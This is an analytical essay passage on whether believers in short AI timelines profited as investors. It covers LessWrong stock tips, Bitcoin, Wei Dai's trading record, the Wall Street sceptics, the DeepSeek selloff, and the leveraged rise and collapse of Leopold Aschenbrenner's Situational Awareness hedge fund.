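The starting date was lucky. AJ Bell's *Boom and bust, where do investors now stand with semiconductor stocks?* (2022) reported in late October that the chip index had fallen 43% since the start of the year, about twice as much as the S&P 500. Anyone who bought chip shares then because they were cheap, with no view on AI, also made a lot of money. The timing was not entirely luck, though, since sapphire did point to the low prices of TSMC and Samsung.

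The number of picks also makes the record look more convincing than it is, because six shares that rise together are closer to one correct prediction than to six. In 2026 Nvidia reached its high on 6 October and TSMC on 5 October. By mid-November Nvidia was 32% below that high after inflation (Total Real Returns), and by 27 November TSMC was 28% below its own (Total Real Returns). The picks' returns can differ in an ordinary year, as Google's and Microsoft's did, but holding several of them offers little protection in a crash.

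One year is also very little data. Over a year, chance moves a measured Sharpe ratio by about 1 in either direction, so an investor whose true ratio is zero has roughly a 2% chance of scoring 2.0 or higher. If a hundred such people posted stock tips, about two would score that high by luck. A longer record helps, but it can still change quickly. Nvidia returned 71% a year over the three years to 17 September 2026, and 45% a year after inflation over the three years to 13 November. If its returns fluctuate by about 40 points a year, as its monthly record suggests, its three-year ratio fell from about 1.6 to about 1.1 in two months.

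People who make money are more likely to report their results than people who lose it. Less than four months after copying the plan from the dialogue, one reader reported being up 30%. sapphire opened the 2022 thread by describing an eightfold gain in net worth over two years, helped by an early purchase of the cryptocurrency Solana. People do occasionally report their mistakes. A Tesla enthusiast in the same thread had predicted that the company's revenue would keep growing by 50% a year, and returned eleven months later to admit that a sceptic had been more right.

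Habryka once tried to get around this by running a virtual portfolio that followed every piece of stock advice LessWrong readers had upvoted. A bet against the truck company Nikola gained so much that it made up more than 60% of the portfolio. He then stopped checking for two months, and the options behind the bet expired worthless because the portfolio website did not exercise them automatically.

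### Bitcoin and Wei Dai's trades

Bitcoin gives a better test of the community because a survey includes people who made nothing. LessWrong first discussed buying it in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents, and Gwern, a well-known writer there, thought it might some day be worth over $10,000. It reached that price in 2017. *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*, which the blogger Scott Alexander posted in January 2018, used a survey of his readers to see who had profited. Of those who had come to his blog from LessWrong, 15% had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency and 3% had made more than $100,000. Among all his readers, 9% had made more than $1,000.

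Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F. He had agreed with the posts and looked up how to buy Bitcoin, but gave up because it was too much work. Ten dollars would have been enough to make $100,000, so he saw the failure as one of acting on the forecast rather than making it. That seems fair, though the forecast was also partly wrong, because Gwern's $10,000 figure was based on Bitcoin becoming the world's currency. Some people who did act lost their coins when the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed, and the survey's figures don't cover losses.

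AI shares were much easier to buy than early Bitcoin, but they offered less room for error. An investor can put $10 into something that might rise ten-thousandfold and forget about it. To get rich from a share that rises tenfold, they have to invest a large part of their savings and keep it there when the price halves.

Wei Dai, who turned down the Anthropic investment, has the best-documented trading record in the community, though most of it has little to do with AI. On 10 February 2020 he put about 10% of his portfolio into options that would pay if the S&P 500 fell, because he thought investors were underestimating COVID-19. The options lost 40% in the first week, then rose to 30 to 50 times their cost as markets crashed. He sold in stages, so his overall return was about tenfold, which roughly doubled his wealth. He then traded almost full time for a couple of years, and by February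 2026 his portfolio had grown about ninefold.

Without the pandemic trade, the gain is about 4.5-fold in six years, or 28% a year, compared with about 15% for the S&P 500. That is a very good record, and a long one by the forums' standards. But Dai says he can't rule out luck without analysing his trades to see how much risk he took. He started calculating his Sharpe ratio when a reader asked for it, but he had over 1,000 monthly statements to go through. In the first pair of statements he compared, one account had lost 20% in a month, and neither he nor two AI systems could find out why. He also believes that a few others in the community have done about as well but keep quiet for privacy, so the published records may leave out some winners as well as many losers.

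### The sceptics

Wall Street has two main doubts about AI, and they have held up very differently over the past two years. One is that AI will disappoint. Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, argued in June 2024 that companies were about to spend around $1 trillion on a technology too expensive and unreliable to solve problems worth that much. The other is that AI works but AI stocks are overpriced, or that the profits will go to someone else.

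David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, put a number on the second version the same month. He took Nvidia's expected yearly sales of AI chips, about $150 billion, and doubled them because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the result because the companies that rent the computing power need a profit margin. AI would therefore have to bring in $600 billion a year from customers to justify the spending, far more than it was earning.

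Other investors doubted that the early leaders would last. *From ‘Britain’s Warren Buffett’ to market sage Rob Arnott* (Hogg, 2024) collected several of their views that February. Rob Arnott, who founded the investment firm Research Affiliates, thought Nvidia's price left no room for bad news. The fund manager Terry Smith cited Yahoo, Nokia and MySpace as early leaders that had faded. He suggested that AI might have no winners, just as nobody in a football crowd sees any better when everyone stands up. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs compared Nvidia to the canal operators of 18th-century London, who attracted heavy investment while the companies shipping goods on the canals made the lasting profits.

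Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, bet against AI shares, including Nvidia's, in 2025. He also argued that Nvidia's largest customers were overstating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would last. A $30,000 chip costs its owner $5,000 a year if it lasts six years and $10,000 a year if it lasts three.

In November 2026 Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, with 93% of it from data centres. That is very hard to reconcile with Covello's version. But it doesn't resolve Cahn's concern, because by his arithmetic chip sales at this rate require about $1.7 trillion a year from AI's customers, almost three times the figure that worried him in 2024. Nvidia's customers are spending this money because they believe in AI, but its revenue can't show whether they will earn it back.

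The second version also fits the share price better. Someone who ignored Covello and Cahn and bought Nvidia at the end of June 2024 had gained about a quarter by early December 2026, while the S&P 500 had gained more than a third. In the year to 13 November 2026, Nvidia's shareholders lost 16% after inflation, even though revenue doubled. The comparison with the index depends on the end date, since in early October the June 2024 buyer was still far ahead. Arnott and Smith still look wrong, because Nvidia roughly doubled after their warnings of early 2024. Anyone who bet against Nvidia in late 2025 had to hold on through new highs in May and October 2026 before the shares fell.

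Some price swings have nothing to do with AI. Nvidia fell 22.9% in the week before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, returned from a brief absence, and rose 31.5% the day he came back, according to *Nvidia feiert Huangs Rückkehr, der S&P 500 holt nur die Hälfte auf* (2026). An investor with three times leverage would have lost more than two thirds of their stake that week, and a lender would probably have closed the position before the rebound.

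The AI trade now looks crowded. In November 2022 a believer in AI could buy TSMC at 17 times earnings from people who were not thinking about language models. By late 2026 news coverage of chip shares was about whether investors had put too much into AI, and on 1 December 62 chip-related companies together gained $500 billion in value. A crowded trade can keep rising, but believing that AI will be important no longer sets an investor apart. To have an edge, an investor would have to expect even faster growth than is already implied by a company with annual sales of over $400 billion.

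### The DeepSeek selloff

The best-known case of markets apparently misreading AI is the fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025. The shares fell because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built models that came close to the best American ones at what seemed a tiny fraction of the cost.

| Date | Event | Nvidia's closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V3 model | $140 |
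| 6 January 2025 | Nvidia reaches a record close | $149 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model (US markets closed) | $138 on the 17th |
| 22 January | First full trading day after the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan | $147 |
| 24 January | Last trading day before the crash | $143 |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app is at the top of Apple's US download chart | $118 (−17%) |
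| 28 January | Partial rebound | $129 (+9%) |
| 31 January | End of the month | $120 |

Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value on January 27, 2025, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The figure that alarmed investors had been public for a month. In its V3 technical report, DeepSeek put the final training run at about $5.6 million of rented chip time and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's R1 model had been available for a week, and Nvidia's shares had risen between the V3 report's release and the selloff.

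If the efficient market hypothesis is right, a price shouldn't fall by a sixth on old news. The hypothesis can still explain some of the delay, because the meaning of the reports was not clear at first. Outsiders needed time to test whether R1 was as good as DeepSeek claimed, and the app's popularity over the weekend was new evidence that ordinary users would switch to a cheaper model. But it is hard to believe that professional investors with billions of dollars in Nvidia learned about V3 only from the app's download figures, so slow attention seems the more likely explanation for much of the delay.

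Whether they then misread the news is a separate question. Many people who follow AI closely thought that cheaper AI would mean more demand for chips. That depends on how much use grows when the price falls. If the cost of running AI falls to a tenth and people use twenty times as much, total spending doubles, but if they use only five times as much, it halves. Economists call the first case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

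Nvidia's revenue has almost tripled since the DeepSeek selloff, from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before. But nobody could be sure of that growth in January 2025, and the size of the fall was defensible, even if its timing was not. Investors didn't have to think that demand would collapse, because a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half as much would justify a drop of about 17%. Other prices that day also suggest that investors put some thought into the selling. Shares in chip and power companies fell sharply, while Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper models, rose.

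It was also hard to profit from understanding DeepSeek better than the market did. A trader who read the V3 report and bet against Nvidia at once would have watched the stock rise to a record before the bet paid off. A trader who thought the crash was a mistake and bought at the close on 27 January gained 9% the next day, but Nvidia fell 13.2% in March. On 7 April it fell to $86.62 during the panic over President Trump's tariffs, according to Barchart's *Nvidia Stock Had a Volatile 2025* (2025). That was 27% below the trader's purchase price, enough to wipe out most of an account with three times leverage. The shares did not return to their 24 January level until June. A trader who bought at the close on 27 January without borrowing and held until the end of June made about a third.

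## Situational Awareness: a hedge fund built on short timelines

Leopold Aschenbrenner has made the largest public bet on short timelines. He founded Columbia University's effective altruism group as a student and later joined an OpenAI team working on the safety of very capable AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting AI that could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He had no investing experience, but he thought the professionals were underestimating AI, writing that "Nvidia analysts still think 2024 might be close to the peak."

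An investor could act on several of the essay's forecasts, though much of it is about national security. Aschenbrenner expected trillions of dollars of investment and hundreds of millions of AI chips a year. He thought single computing clusters would use more than 20% of US electricity by the end of the decade, according to heise online's *Ex-OpenAI employee writes AI essay*. He also expected electricity to limit construction more than chips would, and AI to take business from traditional software companies.

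In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that the forecasts about computing and energy had held up better than those about politics. An EA Forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

### From the essay to a portfolio

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, took its first money on 1 November 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, puts the initial backing at roughly $225 million. It came from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, among others. Aschenbrenner has since said the fund started with just over $100 million. The larger figure may include money that arrived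 soon after, since the fund already held $255 million of US-listed shares at the end of December.

*situational awareness lp* (Kyars, 2026) reconstructs the fund's holdings from regulatory filings. The first filing lists only six companies, which sold electricity, cooling equipment and chips. During 2025 Aschenbrenner added data-centre operators such as CoreWeave, and Bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific and IREN. Miners already had sites with large grid connections, which become valuable to AI companies if electricity is scarce. He also bought makers of memory chips, because AI systems that reason for longer and work in teams need more memory. Shares in one of them, the Korean company SK Hynix, peaked at about 16 times his purchase price.

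The fund's filings up to the end of 2025 list no Nvidia shares. In September 2025 it even held put options, which pay if the share price falls, on Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Broadcom. The filings leave out foreign shares, private companies and short positions, so they show only part of the portfolio.

### What $100 became

The table combines quarterly returns from *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) with figures from the fund's letters to investors. The rows marked "implied" are calculated from the others.

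| Period | Return after fees | $100 from launch | $100 from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | about 0% (implied) | $100 | |
| January–March 2025 | −12% (implied) | $88 | |
| April–June 2025 | +67% | $147 | |
| July–September 2025 | +33% | $196 | |
| October–December 2025 | +56% | $306 | $100 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | $1,650 | $539 |
| July 2026 | −67% | $545 | $178 |
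| August–September 2026 | +6% (implied) | $578 | $189 |

The fund's loss in early 2025 came in the same quarter as the DeepSeek selloff. The fund then roughly tripled by the end of the year. In 2026 it was up about 270% through May, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Hedgeweek. It was up 439% by the end of June, which implies a gain of about 46% in that month.

The fund lost 65% in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5% for the year through September, the Journal reported from Aschenbrenner's letter (Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*). The two figures are consistent, since $100 invested at the start of the year would have grown to $539 by the end of June, and a 65% loss would have reduced that to about $189.

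### How the fund lost two thirds of its value in a month

Stanciuc reports that the fund had leverage of roughly four to one. At that ratio, a fund with $100 of investors' money borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall by about 17%, they are worth $333. The fund still owes $300, so investors have $33 left and have lost two thirds of their money.

The fund's leverage is now ten to one, because it holds $333 of shares on $33 of its own money. If the banks insist on four to one, it has to sell $200 of shares at once. Selling on that scale pushes prices down and can set off further margin calls.

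The real portfolio also included private stakes, options and short positions. Aschenbrenner told investors that for each dollar they had invested, the fund owned about $1.60 of assets and had bet about $1 against other shares, according to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. That seems more plausible than four to one for the fund as a whole. Its largest holdings fell by more than 30% in a month, according to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), and at four to one a 25% fall would have left investors with nothing. With $1.60 of assets per dollar invested, a 30% fall would lose investors 48% of their money, and losses on the short positions and the forced sale could account for the other 19 percentage points. The four-to-one figure may describe only the accounts at the banks, or what the banks were willing to lend.

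The short positions were supposed to protect the fund. Aschenbrenner had bet against the American memory maker Micron to offset his holdings in SK Hynix and the Japanese company Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. He had also bet against software and IT outsourcing companies that he expected AI to damage, and these rose by 30% to 50%. Those bets were a poor hedge because they depended on the same belief as the rest of the portfolio, and companies threatened by AI become more valuable when investors lose confidence in it.

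On Friday 24 July, as losses mounted, Aschenbrenner told investors that it looked like "a particularly good time to add funds", according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown weeks* (2026). Margin calls forced him to start selling the following week. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* describes talks through Wednesday night with Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel, which agreed just before the market opened on Thursday to buy most of the public holdings at a discount. The sale covered about $16 billion of shares.

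The shares jumped by 15% to 29% about a day after the fund sold them, according to 虎嗅网. On $16 billion, that would be a missed gain of roughly $2 billion to $5 billion. US regulators have since sent subpoenas to four banks about the timing of trades, but the inquiry is at an early stage and they have accused nobody of wrongdoing. Nvidia and TSMC both reached new highs in early October, so an investor who held both without borrowing would have recovered any earlier losses by then.

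### Why many investors did worse than the fund

Estimates of the fund's size before the crash range from over $20 billion to $45 billion, partly because it was growing so quickly. Its stake in Anthropic made up about 20% of the portfolio around the end of May. If that stake was already worth the roughly $5 billion reported in July, the whole fund was worth about $25 billion. June's 46% gain would bring that to $36 billion without any new money from investors, close to the nearly $40 billion that 晓静 gives for the end of June.

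A 67% loss on $40 billion leaves about $13 billion, which roughly fits the "more than $10bn" the fund still managed in November. The same loss on $20 billion would have left less than $7 billion. The $45 billion figure may be a brief peak in July or may include borrowed money. The Free Press's *How to Lose $35 Billion* seems to overstate the loss, since 67% of $40 billion is about $27 billion.

These figures also suggest a lot of money arrived late. The fund had just over $4 billion at the start of 2026, and a 439% return would have turned that into about $22 billion by June. The other $18 billion or so would be new investors' money and the gains on it. The main fund had raised only $1.76 billion in total by 10 March, so most of the new money probably came in the spring.

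Someone who invested in November 2024 still had almost six times their money at the end of September 2026. Someone who joined at the end of May 2026 had lost about half, and someone who joined a month later had lost 65%. Anyone who bought in after the fund's gain for the year had passed 88.5% was losing money. The fund's percentage return gives a month when it managed $200 million the same weight as one when it managed $40 billion, so the return can look excellent even if the average dollar invested did badly.

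### The autumn rebound and the November letter

Aschenbrenner stopped borrowing and short selling, but he soon returned to AI shares. At the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power. It also held smaller stakes in Bitcoin miners and in call options on memory and power companies, which pay if share prices rise. A selloff followed in October, as investors worried about high prices and how companies would finance new data centres. SharonAI fell 58% that month, IREN 41% and the data-centre company Nebius 35%, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

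Filings don't show whether the fund still held these shares in October, and the 88.5% gain covers a period that ended before the selloff. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them, or roughly 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. That is a large loss on one company, but it would not force a fund without debt to sell anything else.

The fund kept its Anthropic stake in the July sale, although Aschenbrenner had started negotiating to sell part of it. He first invested in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion. Anthropic listed days before his letter of 24 November, and at the offer price the investment had risen about 14.8-fold. It had been the fund's largest private investment, and after the listing about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies. Aschenbrenner said he might reduce the holding.

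The letter is 167 pages long and bolder than the essay. Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring three ordinary years' worth of AI progress and 2028 to bring "full-on superintelligence", according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). He thinks AI will design chips and write the software that runs on them, which would take away Nvidia's advantage within a few years. For similar reasons, he thinks more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 could lose most of their value. He also expects bond prices to fall as real interest rates rise, much as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023.

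His answer to the payout problem is to own things that earn back their cost before AI makes them obsolete, such as memory and computing power, or things that AI cannot replace, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

*巨亏65%后，25岁“AI股神”再放豪言* (小小, 2026) quotes critics who objected that AI can do a company's work without replacing the company, which also has customers, supply chains and regulators' approval. The letter also contains at least one large factual error. Aschenbrenner wrote that Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash, but the company's filing shows $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the money from the listing. He does acknowledge that scarce computing power is an important limit on his forecast, since AI researchers may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments.

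Aschenbrenner promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," and is looking for a chief risk officer. But less than a week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that he was talking to banks about borrowing again and might raise more money in 2027 (Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*). Neither plan was final. He says in the letter that he expects to sell short again one day and possibly to borrow, at lower levels than before.

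### A good thesis or a leveraged boom

Many commentators concluded that Aschenbrenner was right about AI and wrong about risk. Stanciuc takes this view, and so does the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, who blamed what conviction had done to the size of the positions. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press "You never go full Kelly". He was referring to the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet if the goal is to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a portfolio of shares it is approximately:

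best leverage = expected return above the safe rate / (yearly fluctuation)²

If AI infrastructure shares fluctuate by 60 percentage points a year, the denominator is 0.6² = 0.36. For an investor who expects them to beat the safe rate by 40 points a year, the formula gives leverage of about 1.1, which means almost no borrowing. Leverage of four would make sense only for someone who expects to beat the safe rate by 144 points every year. The formula makes no allowance for the forecast being wrong, so it is dangerous for people who are very confident about AI.

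The less flattering explanation is that the fund's returns came mostly from buying a rising sector with borrowed money. A comparison with the PHLX chip index only partly supports this.

| | Fund | Chip index | Chip index with double leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +205% | about +42% | about +57% |
| Since launch | +478% (to September 2026) | about +95% (to early December 2026) | about +125% (to early December 2026) |

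The last column is a rough estimate that assumes borrowing is adjusted daily, interest is 4.5% and annual volatility is 45%. Double leverage adds surprisingly little because price swings reduce its returns. If the index falls 10% and then recovers fully, a fund with double leverage ends up about 2% down. Triple leverage would have done worse than double in 2025. The "since launch" row makes the fund look better than it should because the fund's figure leaves out the October selloff, but the 2025 row doesn't have this problem. Borrowing to buy the chip index could not easily have produced a 205% return that year.

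The choice of shares therefore mattered a great deal. Buying companies that controlled scarce electricity followed directly from the essay, and it worked far better than buying chip companies in general. The values in the fund's filings imply that IREN rose from about $6 to $38 between the end of March and the end of December 2025, and the data-centre company Applied Digital from under $6 to almost $25, while the chip index rose by about two thirds.

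But these were also small, risky companies, and such shares tend to rise more than the index in a boom and fall more afterwards, as these did in October. A fairer benchmark would be a basket of similar companies, chosen in advance. The Anthropic stake raises a separate problem, because in early 2025 most people who expected transformative AI had no way to buy one.

The Sharpe ratio roughly adjusts for the extra risk. The fund's record covers seven full quarters, from January 2025 to September 2026. If the 439% gain is split evenly between the first two quarters of 2026, the fund's quarterly returns averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 72 percentage points. With a safe rate of 1% a quarter, the ratio is 48 / 72 = 0.67 a quarter, or about 1.3 a year. That is good, though the S&P 500 did slightly better over 2023 and 2024, at roughly 1.6. The ratio somewhat understates Aschenbrenner's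 performance because it counts enormous gains as risk.

Over a period this short, chance moves the yearly ratio by about 0.75 in either direction. About one in 25 funds with no skill would score 1.3 or higher, and Aschenbrenner's fund became famous partly because its returns were so extreme.
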